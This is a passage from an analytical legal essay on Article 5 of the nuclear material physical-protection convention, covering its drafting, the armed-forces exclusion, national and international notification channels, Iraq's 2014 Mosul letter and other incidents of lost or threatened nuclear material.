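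The conference hardly discussed Article 5. When the main committee reached it on 4 July 2005, no delegate commented, and McIntosh sent all five paragraphs to the drafting committee. The final changes were small. The sabotage paragraph now lets states co-ordinate through diplomatic "or" other agreed channels, where the draft had "and". The theft paragraph still has "and", though it seems unlikely that anyone meant to require diplomatic channels for theft but not for sabotage.

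The lack of debate could mean that governments saw little in the paragraph to fear, but a simpler explanation is that the experts had already settled it. France reported general agreement on more than 90% of the experts' draft, and the conference's president, A. J. Baer of Switzerland, warned delegates that if they opened the "package" they might be unable to close it again. Either way, the conference debates do not help clarify what "decide on appropriate steps" requires.

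### What the conference argued about instead

Paraguay proposed extending the convention to radiological material and facilities. The change would have covered the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry, and created a duty to inform other states when someone stole one. Luxembourg pointed out that terrorists were more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon. But several delegations thought the change was too large for a one-week conference, and the American delegate said his country's regulator would not welcome having to protect every dental surgery. Paraguay withdrew the proposal the next day.

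The conference also dropped a draft clause that protected navigational rights. Argentina and other coastal states wanted the clause to cover their rights at sea too, including the right to protect their waters from pollution. When the delegates could not agree on wording, McIntosh proposed deleting the clause, and the committee accepted.

The hardest argument was about armed forces. Article 2(4)(b) excludes from the Convention what armed forces do in wartime. It also excludes what a state's military forces do in the exercise of their official duties, "inasmuch as" other rules of international law govern it, and this second exclusion can apply in peacetime.

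Mexico objected that this created a loophole. It argued that if a soldier sabotaged a nuclear plant in peacetime, other countries might be unable to use the convention to request his extradition. Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan had similar concerns. Before the conference, China had offered a compromise that became Article 2(4)(c), which says that nothing in the convention authorises the use or threat of force against nuclear material or facilities used for peaceful purposes. This prevents a government from citing the convention as permission for an attack, but the convention still does not cover the attack itself.

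Mexico also wanted to replace "inasmuch as" with "insofar as". "Inasmuch as" can mean "to the extent that", in which case the convention still covers military activity that no other international rule governs. It can also mean "because", in which case all official military activity is excluded, on the assumption that other rules govern it. The United States and the United Kingdom said the change would be substantive, and Canada wanted to keep the wording of existing terrorism treaties. Mexico gave way on the understanding that it was accepting the Spanish text, which it thought had the narrower exclusion. Austria, the lead sponsor, said the convention should apply where no other international law did. That supports Mexico's reading, as does the principle that a treaty's exceptions should not be read so broadly that they defeat its rules.

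The conference could not agree on who belongs to a state's "military forces" either. Argentina proposed a definition from an earlier treaty on terrorist bombings, and many delegations supported it. Russia resisted because the definition did not fit its own law. McIntosh explained that interior ministry forces, which are not part of the regular military, guarded Russia's nuclear facilities. The American delegate argued that Russia's ability to ratify the Amendment was more important than defining the term, and the committee left it undefined.

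### What the armed-forces exclusion removes

The exclusion clearly affects the convention's criminal provisions. Parties must prosecute or extradite a terrorist who blows up a reactor's cooling system. They have no such duty under the convention if a pilot destroys the same system on orders during a war, although the pilot may have broken the law of war.

Article 2(4)(b) excludes the activities of armed forces from the convention, but its effect on Article 5 is less certain. If an army shells a power station and the government there expects radiation to reach a neighbour, one could argue that there has been no "sabotage" to report, because the convention does not govern the shelling. But a civilian government's warning to its neighbour about fallout is not an activity of armed forces. The case for keeping the duty to warn seems slightly stronger, because such a warning does not restrict what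 any army may do.

The argument for keeping the threat duty is weaker. Several delegates had in mind Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. If a government learned that an ally was planning a similar raid, a duty to warn the target would interfere with a military operation, which is what the exclusion was presumably meant to prevent. The government could also argue that the convention does not govern the raid because the United Nations Charter does. The state with the reactor would probably have no right to a warning under Article 5, although if the plotters were terrorists, the government would at least have to decide how to inform it.

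## How does a notice get from a nuclear site to another government?

Article 5 governs only the message that one government sends to another. Before that, someone at the site has to notice that material is gone and tell the authorities, who must then decide whom to inform abroad. Afterwards, the office that receives the message has to pass it to people who can search for the material. The convention sets a time limit only for the message between governments, and that limit is vague.

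| Step | Who tells whom | Time limit in the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The site operator tells the national regulator | None |
| 2 | The regulator tells the officials who decide whom to inform abroad | None |
| 3 | The government informs other states | "As soon as possible" |
| 4 | The receiving office tells its own police and border guards | None |

### From the site to the regulator

National law has to supply the deadline for the first step. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear sites, and its rule at 10 CFR 73.1200 requires them to report security events to its operations centre. The NRC's *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2022), a guide for licence holders, describes four main deadlines:

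| Deadline | What the operator must report |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An attack that is under way or imminent, a warning of one expected within 12 hours, or the start of a security response under the site's plans |
| 1 hour | Reason to believe that someone has committed, attempted or threatened a "significant security event", or a warning of an attack more than 12 hours away |
| 4 hours | An event that has affected security at a site or during a shipment |
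| 8 hours | A failure in the security programme |

An armed raid on a plutonium store would fall under the fifteen-minute deadline. A quiet theft by an employee fits best under the one-hour deadline, and "reason to believe" means the operator can't wait for proof. The phrase is close to "has reason to know", which the negotiators left out of Article 5. An American plant manager who ignores obvious signs of a theft is therefore in a weaker legal position than a government that does the same.

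The fifteen-minute deadline applies to power reactors, stores of spent fuel and sites that may hold a Category I quantity of weapons-usable material. It also applies to shipments of spent fuel, high-level waste and Category I material. Research reactors and sites with smaller quantities have an hour. For most events, the operator must send a written report within 60 days of the first call. The NRC also has procedures for adding important information later and for retracting a report, so an operator can call before it is sure of the facts.

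The NRC tightened these deadlines in stages. In 1981 operators had to telephone within one hour or 24 hours, depending on the event. In 1987 the NRC extended the one-hour deadline to more kinds of events and replaced the 24-hour call with a written log that inspectors can read. After the attacks of September 2001 it asked some operators to voluntarily report hostile acts within 15 minutes, and later made this a requirement.

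American licence holders must also report the suspected loss, theft or deliberate disclosure of classified information. Article 5 has no equivalent rule because it covers only material. If someone copied a plant's secret enrichment designs and took nothing else, the operator would have to tell American officials, but Article 5 would not require the United States to tell anyone abroad.

### Why the duty between states depends on the operator

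A government cannot tell other states about a theft until it learns of the theft itself. Many nuclear sites belong to companies or universities, and an operator that has lost plutonium may delay reporting it because it hopes to find the material or fears a fine or the loss of its licence. If the operator waits a week, neighbouring states find out a week later than they could have, even though the government may have complied with Article 5 throughout.

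The amended convention deals with this problem only indirectly. Article 2A requires each party to have a legal framework for physical protection. Under one of the article's principles, licence holders and authorities should prepare and practise plans for responding to a theft, but parties need to apply the principles only as far as is reasonable and practicable. Such a plan would presumably include a call to the regulator, but the convention sets no deadline for it. States that are party only to the original convention have not accepted these obligations.

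One government can check whether another has a reporting rule by reading the laws that parties send to the IAEA. The convention doesn't specify a format for this information, though according to the IAEA, states have developed an optional template. A government might therefore find a regulation with deadlines, or only the title of a statute.

Even a strict reporting rule allows some delay. In the earlier example, staff found a can of plutonium missing at six in the morning and saw camera footage of the theft at eight. Under the American rule, the factory would have to call its regulator by nine at the latest, and perhaps by seven, since the disappearance of a can from a guarded vault is already a reason to suspect theft. The thief could have crossed the nearby border before the factory's deadline for telling its own government.

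### Who decides whether to inform another state?

The NRC says it needs the fifteen-minute deadline so that it can alert other licence holders and the Department of Homeland Security's National Operations Center, all of which are in the United States. Alerting them quickly makes sense because an attack on one American plant may be the first of several. A foreign government, however, will hear of the attack only if an official decides to tell it.

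A nuclear regulator knows what is missing and how dangerous it is, but it rarely conducts foreign policy. The foreign ministry can contact other governments but may not know whether 50 grams of plutonium is a lot. The police may want silence while they follow a suspect, and an intelligence agency may object that a notice would reveal a source. Each could have a fair reason to wait, and several short delays can add up to a day even if nobody decided to conceal the theft. Article 6 lets a party withhold some secret information, so the agencies may also argue about what to leave out.

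A government can avoid much of this by deciding in advance who may send a notice and what that person may disclose without further permission. A duty officer with a contact list and a short prepared message could then warn neighbouring governments within minutes. The convention does not require this. Article 5(1) requires only that each party tell the others whom to contact.

### What a point of contact does

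According to the IAEA, a point of contact coordinates and facilitates co-operation and the exchange of information. After a theft, the contact in the state that lost the material would send the notice or have someone else send it, and the contact in the receiving state would pass it to the right people. The same offices would then handle questions about what the material looks like or who will collect it.

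The convention lets each party choose which office serves as its point of contact. The most likely choices are foreign ministries, permanent missions to the IAEA and national atomic energy authorities, because the IAEA asked parties to use one of these three when it invited them to a meeting of contacts in 2024. An atomic energy authority will immediately understand a message about enriched uranium and probably has the plant's telephone number. A foreign ministry is better placed to reach other governments and other ministries. A permanent mission in Vienna is close to the IAEA and other countries' diplomats, but may be thousands of kilometres from the stolen material.

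The point of contact's office hours may matter more than which ministry it belongs to. Article 5(1) does not require the contact to answer at night or speak any particular language, and it does not expressly require a party to update its entry when the responsible official changes jobs. A party could comply with the wording by naming an office that is open only during weekday business hours.

Parties may exchange these details directly or through the IAEA, which keeps the list on its password-protected website, NUSEC. The list includes both points of contact and the competent authorities responsible for physical protection, though a foreign official will find both only if the party has supplied them. Including the authorities partly makes up for a weakness in the amended text, which no longer requires the contact to be an office that can organise a search.

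The IAEA's public description of the list does not give the number of parties on it. A count would be informative but would not fully measure compliance, because a party could meet its duty without appearing on the list by giving its details directly to every other party. Most compliant parties have probably used the IAEA, since they would otherwise have to write to more than 160 parties. Even a long list could include many telephone numbers that no longer work.

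There are sensible reasons to restrict access to the list. A public list would attract hoax calls, and a thief could use it to send a false report that the material had turned up elsewhere. Officials can also check whether a message is genuine by calling the sender back on the number in the restricted list. But the restriction means that outsiders cannot tell which governments have failed to name a contact.

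### Point of contact, embassy or the IAEA

Article 5 does not require a government to send its notice through the point of contact. The government may prefer to use its embassy, particularly if the two countries' nuclear officials have never met. An ambassador can deliver a message to a senior official in person and explain what the sending government wants. But this usually takes longer than a telephone call, and the ambassador may know nothing about nuclear material. If the matter is urgent, the point of contact could telephone first and the embassy could follow with a formal note.

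Embassies are more important when the threatened state is outside the convention, because that state has no duty to name a point of contact. A party may still have to inform it. If the two governments have no diplomatic relations, they could use a third country's embassy or ask the IAEA to pass the message on.

A notice sent through the IAEA would reach many states at once, but a government that wants a quick and discreet search might prefer to tell only its neighbours at first. Reporting the theft to the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), the IAEA's voluntary record of material outside regulatory control, would not by itself ensure that the right neighbour hears in time.

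Police and customs services often have their own contacts across the border, so a police officer might be the first to call the other state. If the government approves the call, it would arguably count as an "appropriate step", since Article 5(2)(a) doesn't prescribe a channel. But the foreign police might then search for a stolen car without knowing that it contains nuclear material.

The receiving government also has to act on the notice. If a notice reaches a foreign ministry at three in the morning, someone has to read it, understand it and telephone the border guards.

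### The annual meetings

The IAEA invites the parties' representatives to Vienna every year for the Points of Contact Meeting. The tenth took place on 19 and 20 November 2024, so the series probably began around 2015, shortly before the Amendment came into force. According to the IAEA, 95 participants came from 59 parties, a little over a third of all parties. They discussed the role of points of contact and competent authorities, the duty to send in national laws, and difficulties in carrying out the convention.

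This turnout is a poor guide to how many parties could handle a notice. A party may have a well-run contact office and send nobody, and the people who attend may not be the ones who would receive a notice, since the IAEA lets each party choose its participants. The invitation, dated 10 September 2024, asked for names by 7 October, less than four weeks later. Most parties had to pay for their own travel. The IAEA had limited funds to help, normally for one person per party, and only if it expected that person to make an important contribution. The meeting was in English. Small countries with no nuclear plants could reasonably have decided the trip was not worth the cost.

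Still, meeting in person for two days probably does some good, because an official who has met a counterpart is more likely to call early, before the facts are certain. The IAEA's short account of the 2024 meeting mentions shared experiences and lessons, but not a test of the contact list. Such a test would take little effort. The agency could send every contact a message on a Sunday night and count the replies the next morning.

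NTI says the next meeting was due on 15 and 16 December 2025 but gives no attendance for it. NTI stopped updating its page in April 2026 and lists no meeting for that year.

### The separate system for radiation emergencies

The IAEA has a much more developed system for radiation emergencies. Its Incident and Emergency Centre is available around the clock, has standard report forms and runs exercises with governments. The *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* sets out the arrangements, and its attachments list official contact points in states and international organisations. The IAEA describes these contacts as staff trained in emergency preparedness and response. It keeps this list from the public too, so that the channels remain free for emergencies.

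The contacts use a secure website called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). A government can post an urgent notification there, add information as events develop, and ask other countries for information or help. According to an undated IAEA brochure, USIE has over 1,400 registered users from more than 150 member states. Officials can look up whom to call about a theft in the list on NUSEC, but USIE also lets them send the message and any later reports to many governments at once.

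It is less clear whether a government could use these arrangements for a theft that releases no radiation. The manual concerns nuclear and radiological emergencies, and the IAEA says USIE is for emergencies "irrespective of" their cause, so a deliberate act can qualify. A government could reasonably treat the theft of spent fuel or plutonium as an emergency before anything had escaped, because spent fuel could injure anyone who came close to it and plutonium could harm a person who opened the can and breathed in dust.

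The theft of fresh highly enriched uranium is harder to describe as a radiological emergency. The uranium gives off little radiation, so a thief could carry several kilograms without endangering anyone nearby. It is still one of the thefts other governments would most want to hear about, because someone might later make a bomb from the uranium. The manual therefore probably covers some thefts that release no radioactive material, but it is not a dependable substitute for an Article 5 notice.

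A government could still post such a notice on USIE, and that might be the fastest way to reach many countries. But the message would go to people who prepare for contaminated milk and evacuations, and they would have to find the police and customs officials who could search for a thief.

States are better equipped to meet their duty to inform others after sabotage than after theft, because the emergency system exists to handle radiation that may cross a border. After sabotage, a government could warn its neighbours at any hour through trained contacts, using a form they already know. To report a theft, it may have only a name on a list and a telephone number that nobody has tested.

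## How often have states used Article 5?

A government is known to have publicly invoked Article 5 only once. On 8 July 2014, Iraq wrote to the UN Secretary-General that "terrorist groups" had seized nuclear material at the University of Mosul, and cited the article by number.

The count of one is a minimum, because the convention does not create a public register of Article 5 notices and none exists. In the Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979), neither the reports that parties owe the depositary under Article 14 nor the depositary's announcements under Article 22 include notices of theft. A government can comply with Article 5 by telephoning one neighbour in confidence, so there could have been dozens of such calls with no public record.

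For most of the convention's life, the parties did not explain to one another how they were applying it. *Open Debate of the United Nations Security Council* (2017), a statement from the American think tank FDD, pointed out that there were no review meetings at which they presented national reports. The first review conference on the amended text did not meet until 2022.

### Iraq's letter

Militants had controlled Mosul, in northern Iraq, since 9 June 2014. They belonged to the group that renamed itself the Islamic State that month. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Mohamed Ali Alhakim, signed the letter, which the organisation published as the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 July 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2014). It presents its information as given "in accordance with paragraph 2 of article V" of the convention and lists what the university held:

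- 25.716 kg of uranium compounds in the Department of Chemistry;
- 10.060 kg of uranium compounds and 0.125 kg of thorium compounds in the Department of Earth Science;
- 3.775 kg of uranium compounds, again in the Department of Chemistry.

The uranium compounds weigh 39.551 kg in total, but the uranium in them weighs less. Uranyl nitrate, a common laboratory chemical, is a little less than half uranium by weight. Iraq did not need to list the thorium, which is not nuclear material under the convention. The chemistry department may have had two storerooms, or someone may have copied the wrong name into the third entry.

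According to the letter, the university had used the materials in very limited quantities for study and research, and Iraq had declared them to the IAEA. The letter warns that terrorists could use them in an attack or smuggle them out of the country. It asks for help and for the UN to circulate it as a Security Council document.

### Did the convention bind Iraq yet?

Iraq had deposited its accession with the IAEA in Vienna on 7 July, the day before the letter. Under Article 19(2), the convention enters into force for a new party on the thirtieth day after the deposit. The IAEA's treaty list gives that date as 6 August 2014 for Iraq, so Article 5 did not bind Iraq until 29 days after it sent the letter. A state that has agreed to a treaty should not undermine it while waiting for it to take effect, but it does not yet have to carry it out, so Iraq's notice was voluntary.

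Iraq's request for help had a firmer legal basis, because Article 5(2) requires parties to help "any State that so requests", not only each other. According to the IAEA's *Iraq Accedes to Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2014), Iraq's accession brought the number of parties to 150. The other 149 therefore arguably owed Iraq their co-operation even before it joined, as far as was feasible and their own laws allowed. Iraq could have made the same request on 10 June without joining the Convention.

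The timing suggests that Iraq wanted to cite the convention when it asked for help. This is a guess, since governments usually need months to approve a treaty and the timing could be a coincidence. The IAEA's announcement of the accession does not mention Mosul.

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security lapse in Iraq* (2014) said that Iraq had joined a convention that obliges other nations to come to its aid. It also said that under Article 5, parties will use the IAEA to tell each other about thefts. Article 5 also lets parties tell each other directly, but Iraq did neither and instead wrote to the United Nations in New York.

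### A month's delay and a very wide audience

If Article 5 had bound Iraq from the start, it would have been hard to argue that a letter sent 29 days after the city fell informed other states "as soon as possible". Iraqi officials may not have known for some time whether militants had entered the storerooms, and the government was also dealing with the loss of its second city. But once an armed group controlled the campus, there was at least a credible threat of theft, and officials in Baghdad presumably already had the stock figures.

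Iraq may have warned some governments privately before July. The IAEA's public response is weak evidence that Iraq had not told the agency much. Its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, said the agency was aware of Iraq's notification and was "in contact to seek further details", according to a Reuters report carried by the Lincoln Daily News.

Iraq also chose an unusual recipient. It named no states that it thought were concerned and asked for the letter to be circulated to the Security Council, whose members that year included only one of Iraq's neighbours, Jordan. Mosul is much closer to Syria and Turkey than to Jordan. Turkish officials could read the letter because it was a public UN document, but publication does not ensure that the right border guards hear about the uranium. The letter was better suited to reaching governments that might send weapons or money.

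Iraq gave the uranium's weight to the nearest gram but did not say whether it was enriched, which was the most important fact. It also did not describe the containers or the chemical form of the material, so the letter would not have helped a customs officer recognize it. Article 5 does not require any of these details.

### How dangerous was the uranium?

By 10 July Tudor had said the IAEA believed from initial information that the material was "low grade" and would not present a significant safety, security or proliferation risk, although any loss of regulatory control was a cause for concern. An American government source told Reuters that the uranium was not thought to be enriched.

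Outside experts agreed. Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector at the IAEA, thought the material could be laboratory chemicals or radiation shielding made of natural or depleted uranium. He said nobody could make a nuclear explosive from that amount, and that it was not good enough even for a dirty bomb, though all uranium compounds are poisonous. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said UN inspectors had searched the Mosul region repeatedly for a decade after the 1991 Gulf War and knew what was there. Matthew Bunn's commentary *ISIS seizes nuclear material, but that's not the reason to worry* described the compounds as useless to a terrorist group trying to build a nuclear bomb.

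Iraq's own description was far more alarming. Iraq wrote in its letter that such materials "can be used in manufacturing weapons of mass destruction", which is true of natural uranium only if the holder also has an enrichment plant or a reactor. Iraq was asking for military and political support, so it had an obvious reason to describe the danger in the strongest terms, though it may simply have been cautious.

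If some of the uranium was depleted, Article 5 probably did not cover that part. Depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. It is therefore neither enriched nor natural, and falls outside the definition of nuclear material. Chemical suppliers often sell depleted uranium compounds. The only known public notice under Article 5 may therefore have concerned material partly outside the convention, and it came from a state that the convention did not yet bind.

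The notice was still useful because it prompted the IAEA to assess the risk publicly within two days, and other governments learned that they probably did not need to search for bomb material. A false alarm about uranium could have wasted a lot of police time in the summer of 2014.

### What happened to the material later

Iraq's Foreign Ministry said the authorities had started planning to dispose of the samples before the militants arrived, but the security situation had prevented the work, TradeArabia reported. Iraqi forces retook the university in January 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraqi Forces Take Chemical Weapons Site* (2017), the Islamic State had reportedly made mustard agent there. The Global Coalition's *Inside newly-liberated Mosul University, remnants of Islamic State ‘last stand’* reported that militants had taken materials from the research laboratories,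 including radioactive ones. It is unclear whether these were the uranium compounds in Iraq's letter, and there seems to be no public account of anyone recovering them.

Mosul also held radioactive cobalt, which was more dangerous than the uranium and which the letter did not mention. *Cobalt 60 Sources in Mosul*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, describes how the institute's staff worked out that the city apparently had two cobalt sources that someone could have used in a dirty bomb. The institute sent a confidential study to the United States and other friendly governments and published nothing until the sources had been recovered intact. Article 5 does not cover cobalt, and a private institute has no duties under it, but the episode shows that a warning can reach several governments and stay secret until the danger has passed.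 If Iraq had publicised the cobalt as it did the uranium, it might have told the militants what to look for.

### Other incidents that could have led to a notice

The table covers the same questions for other incidents in which a state might have used Article 5. "None known" means that no public citation of the article is known, though a state may have cited it privately.

| Incident | Public citation of Article 5 | Who told whom | How fast | What followed |
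|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looting at Tuwaitha, Iraq, 2003 | None known | Reports of looting reached the IAEA | Unclear | Inspectors recovered all but a minute amount |
| Crimea, 2014 | None known | Ukraine told the IAEA | 10 days after the referendum on joining Russia | Russia kept control |
| Mosul, Iraq, 2014 | Yes, by Iraq | Iraq told the UN Secretary-General | 29 days after the city fell | The IAEA judged the risk low; no known recovery |
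| Donetsk and Luhansk, 2015 | None known | Ukraine told the IAEA | About a year after fighting began | Unclear |
| Enriched uranium seized in Georgia and Moldova, 2006–2011 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Police kept the uranium |
| Missing drums in Libya, 2023 | None known | The IAEA told its member states | One day after inspectors noticed | Most of the uranium turned up |
| Feared attack at Zaporizhzhia, June 2023 | None; Ukraine cited other law | Ukraine told the IAEA and many others | Unclear | The IAEA circulated the appeal |
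| Threat to Ukrainian plants, July 2023 | None; Ukraine cited other law | Ukraine told the IAEA | Two days | The IAEA circulated the note |
| Drones at the Kursk plant, October 2023 | None | Russia told the IAEA | Four days | The IAEA circulated the note |
| Alleged attack on the Kursk plant, August 2024 | Unclear | Russia told the IAEA, according to Vladimir Putin | Within a day | The IAEA's head planned a visit |

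Among these cases, only Iraq explicitly and publicly invoked Article 5, in its letter. Another invocation is most likely to be found in the Georgian and Moldovan cases, because police there recovered material that was probably stolen abroad.

### Material in territory the government has lost

A few months earlier, Ukraine had faced much the same problem as Iraq. Chumak (2016) records in *The Implications of the Ukraine Conflict for National Nuclear Security Policy* that the Ukrainian regulator told the IAEA on 26 March 2014 that it had lost control of nuclear material in Crimea. The peninsula had a small research reactor at a university in Sevastopol. On 8 April 2015 the regulator sent a similar report about Donetsk and Luhansk, the eastern regions where separatists had taken territory.

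Unlike Iraq, Ukraine was already bound by the original convention, which had been in force there since August 1993, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*. But the Crimean report concerned material under Ukraine's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and that agreement was probably the more natural channel. A safeguards agreement already specifies whom a government should notify about material it can no longer account for, and the IAEA has records of what ought to be there.

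An Article 5 notice would also have achieved little. Its main use is to help other governments look for stolen material, but everyone knew where the Sevastopol reactor was and who controlled it. Russia announced that it had taken full responsibility for nuclear facilities in Crimea, while Ukraine told the UN that it kept jurisdiction over them. A notice could not have settled their dispute over who owned the material.

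Ukraine seems to have thought the convention was inadequate here. It sent the IAEA proposed changes that would make an occupying state fully responsible for what happens at a nuclear facility, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine invites IAEA to make Russia bear responsibility for nuclear facilities*. The current amended convention contains no such rule.

Libya's government may have learned from the IAEA that uranium was missing. On 14 March 2023, inspectors visited a site outside government control and found that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told member states the next day in a confidential statement, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member states* (2023). A warning one day after discovery is excellent, but the uranium may already have been missing for months, because the IAEA had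 planned the inspection for 2022 and postponed it for security reasons.

DW reported that forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the general who controlled eastern Libya, said on the Thursday that they had recovered all ten drums about 5 kilometres from the warehouse, near the border with Chad. Mining Weekly's *IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for* says the agency later told its members that most of the material had been found at the site. Inspectors had gone back on 21 March and watched people move the uranium into storage, according to Libya Security Monitor's *IAEA inspectors locate most of the missing uranium in southern Libya* (2023). A relatively small amount was still unaccounted for.

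The drums contained uranium ore concentrate, the powder that a mill produces from ore. Because concentrate is processed, it probably counts as nuclear material despite the exception for ore. It is harder to tell whether anyone had stolen it. Drums found 5 kilometres away may have been stolen and abandoned, or moved for another reason. If they were merely missing, Libya could have argued that it had nothing to report. After the IAEA's statement, a Libyan notice would have added little for the agency's members unless it included information about suspects or vehicles.

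The looting of Tuwaitha, Iraq's old nuclear complex, followed a similar course. IAEA inspectors went to the site in June 2003, after reports of looting that year, and recovered, repackaged and resealed nearly all of the material. Iraq had not joined the convention, but the United States, whose forces were occupying the country, had, and it could have notified Iraq's neighbours. Whether it did so privately is unknown.

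In all of these cases, the government of the country where the material was located had little or no control of the site. Article 5 works best when a functioning government discovers a theft in a building it can search.

### Smugglers caught in Georgia and Moldova

Police in Georgia caught smugglers with small amounts of highly enriched uranium in 2006 and 2010, and police in Moldova did the same in 2011. These cases are much closer to what the negotiators had in mind than the capture of a university, because the uranium was of a kind useful in weapons and had probably crossed at least one border. A party that makes such a seizure should inform the likely country of origin first, since more material may be missing from the same store.

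It is unclear whether either government cited Article 5 in messages abroad. Officials have reason to avoid publicity during a police investigation, because a smuggler's suppliers may flee if they learn of the arrest. The Georgian arrest of early 2006 became widely known only about a year later. If a notice went to Moscow or another capital in the meantime, the public would not have seen it.

States on the Black Sea coast reported about a quarter of the world's known incidents between 1993 and 2017, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper on Ukraine and the Black Sea, SIPRI (2023). That figure includes radioactive sources from hospitals and industry as well as nuclear material, so not every incident was an occasion to use Article 5. SIPRI thinks nearby contested territory encourages smuggling and the abandonment of sources more than any other factor. This fits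 the Iraqi, Libyan and Ukrainian cases fairly well.

### Letters about nuclear plants in wartime

Since 2022 Ukraine and Russia have sent the IAEA many letters about attacks on nuclear plants. Both have joined the Amendment, so its sabotage paragraph could in principle apply, subject to the exclusion for armed forces. Neither country cites the convention as a reason for writing in any of the 2023 letters described below.

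On 29 June 2023 Ukraine sent the IAEA an appeal from its parliament, which the agency published as *Communication dated 29 June 2023 received from the Permanent Mission of Ukraine* (2023). The parliament said that Russia was planning a terrorist act, or a deliberately caused accident, at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant. It addressed the appeal to the UN, the IAEA, the European Union, NATO, and foreign parliaments and governments. For its legal basis, it relied on the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which bans attacks on nuclear power plants. Article 5 would not have required this warning, because the threatened plant was Ukraine's own.

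Ukraine wrote again twelve days later. The IAEA's *Communication dated 11 July 2023 received from the Permanent Mission of Ukraine* (2023) concerns a post of 9 July by Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. According to the note, he threatened to strike three Ukrainian nuclear plants and nuclear facilities elsewhere in Europe. This letter is closer to the duty in Article 5(3)(a), since some of the targets were abroad. But the states concerned could read the post themselves, and it is doubtful whether the convention covers a threat of military attack. Ukraine again cited the Geneva Protocols, along with a 2009 IAEA General Conference decision against attacks on nuclear facilities.

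Ukraine wanted other states to condemn Russia, so it cited rules it accused Russia of breaking. Article 5 did not suit that purpose because it does not prohibit an attack on a power plant. Iraq wanted help, so Article 5 was a reasonable choice.

Russia's note of 30 October 2023 looks most like a sabotage notice. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the Agency* (2023) describes three Ukrainian drones at the Kursk plant on the evening of 26 October. Two did not detonate, and the third exploded beside the spent fuel store at 23:30, damaging the front of the building. Russia gave times and locations, reported that radiation remained normal, warned of possible "trans-border consequences" and asked the IAEA to inform all members "as soon as possible". A neighbouring government would have learned more from this note than from Iraq's letter, but the note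 came four days after the attack, too late to be useful if the fuel store had leaked.

Article 5(3)(b) probably did not require Russia to send the report, since normal radiation levels gave it little reason to expect contamination abroad. Russia used much of the text to blame Ukraine and its Western supporters, so the report was also a diplomatic protest.

Russia, like Iraq, has sent information through the United Nations in New York. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), it forwarded a note about Zaporizhzhia to the Secretary-General and the Security Council. Its ambassador cited no treaty in the covering letter as the basis for sending the note.

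The speed of later messages varied. In August 2024, Putin said that Ukraine had tried to strike the Kursk plant the previous night and that Russia had already informed the IAEA, according to Meduza's *Putin says Ukraine attempted attack on Kursk Nuclear Power Plant* (2024). After another drone strike started a fire there, the IAEA said only that it was aware of media reports, as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Drone strike sparks fire at Kursk NPP*. Russia may have told the agency more in private.

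The IAEA can often learn what is happening at Ukrainian plants without a letter. According to Fedchenko's *Attacks on nuclear installations in Ukraine and the response missions*, the agency kept teams at five Ukrainian nuclear sites throughout 2023, with up to 13 staff in all. The teams reported on conditions there, and the Director General passed their findings to the agency's governing board every quarter. This gave other governments information that did not depend on either side admitting an attack, although Russia delayed or refused the Zaporizhzhia team's access to parts of the plant.

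Ukraine has also described Russia's conduct at Zaporizhzhia as theft. In October 2025 its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the disconnection of the plant from Ukraine's grid "an attempted theft of a peaceful Ukrainian nuclear facility", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine accuses Russia of hiding dangerous actions at Zaporizhzhia NPP from IAEA* (2025). Taking a power station does not trigger the theft duty in Article 5, although taking the fuel inside might. A lawyer for Ukraine could argue that an army that seizes a plant also unlawfully takes its fuel. That argument would first have to overcome the armed-forces exclusion, and the states that Ukraine might inform have known about the occupation since 2022.

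## Why is there so little public evidence of the duty being used?

Iraq's 2014 letter is the only known public use of Article 5 since the convention came into force in 1987. Five explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once: governments send notices but keep them secret, few thefts concern another country, governments use other channels, the wording lets them stay silent, and nobody checks whether they comply.

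The two best-supported explanations are that thefts requiring a notice are rare and that governments reporting missing material usually tell the IAEA under some other arrangement. Nobody checks compliance either, though this better explains why the public can't see notices than why governments might not send them. Secrecy probably hides some notices, but nobody outside government can say how many. Little evidence suggests that the duty's loose wording has kept governments silent, although it would make silence easier to defend.

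### The database of lost and stolen material

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) is the best source on how often nuclear material goes missing. The agency set it up in 1995, after smuggling of nuclear and other radioactive material increased. It now has 145 participating states, and all reporting is voluntary.

Each state names a contact, who sends the IAEA a notification form about an incident. The agency reviews it and passes the information to contacts in the other participating states and to selected staff at international organisations. Gredinger and Kancsar explain in *Missing or Stolen* that this can help authorities find lost or stolen material and link related cases. Only the participating states have full access to the data. Nuclear Engineering International reports that INTERPOL, the World Customs Organization and the UN's drugs and crime office have limited access.

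The IAEA sorts incidents by whether they had anything to do with trafficking or malicious use. Its figures for 1993 to 2025, published in March 2026, are:

| Link to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 |
| Unclear | 1,120 |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 |
| Total | 4,626 |

In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents, compared with 147 in 2024 and a long-term average of about 180 a year. The IAEA attributed the rise from 2024 to states reporting older cases late.

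These totals partly reflect how diligently states report. A jump in 2006 and 2007 came from one state changing its reporting practice. In 2025, 111 of the participating states reported nothing, and the published figures do not show which of them had incidents to report.

### Few of these incidents fall under Article 5

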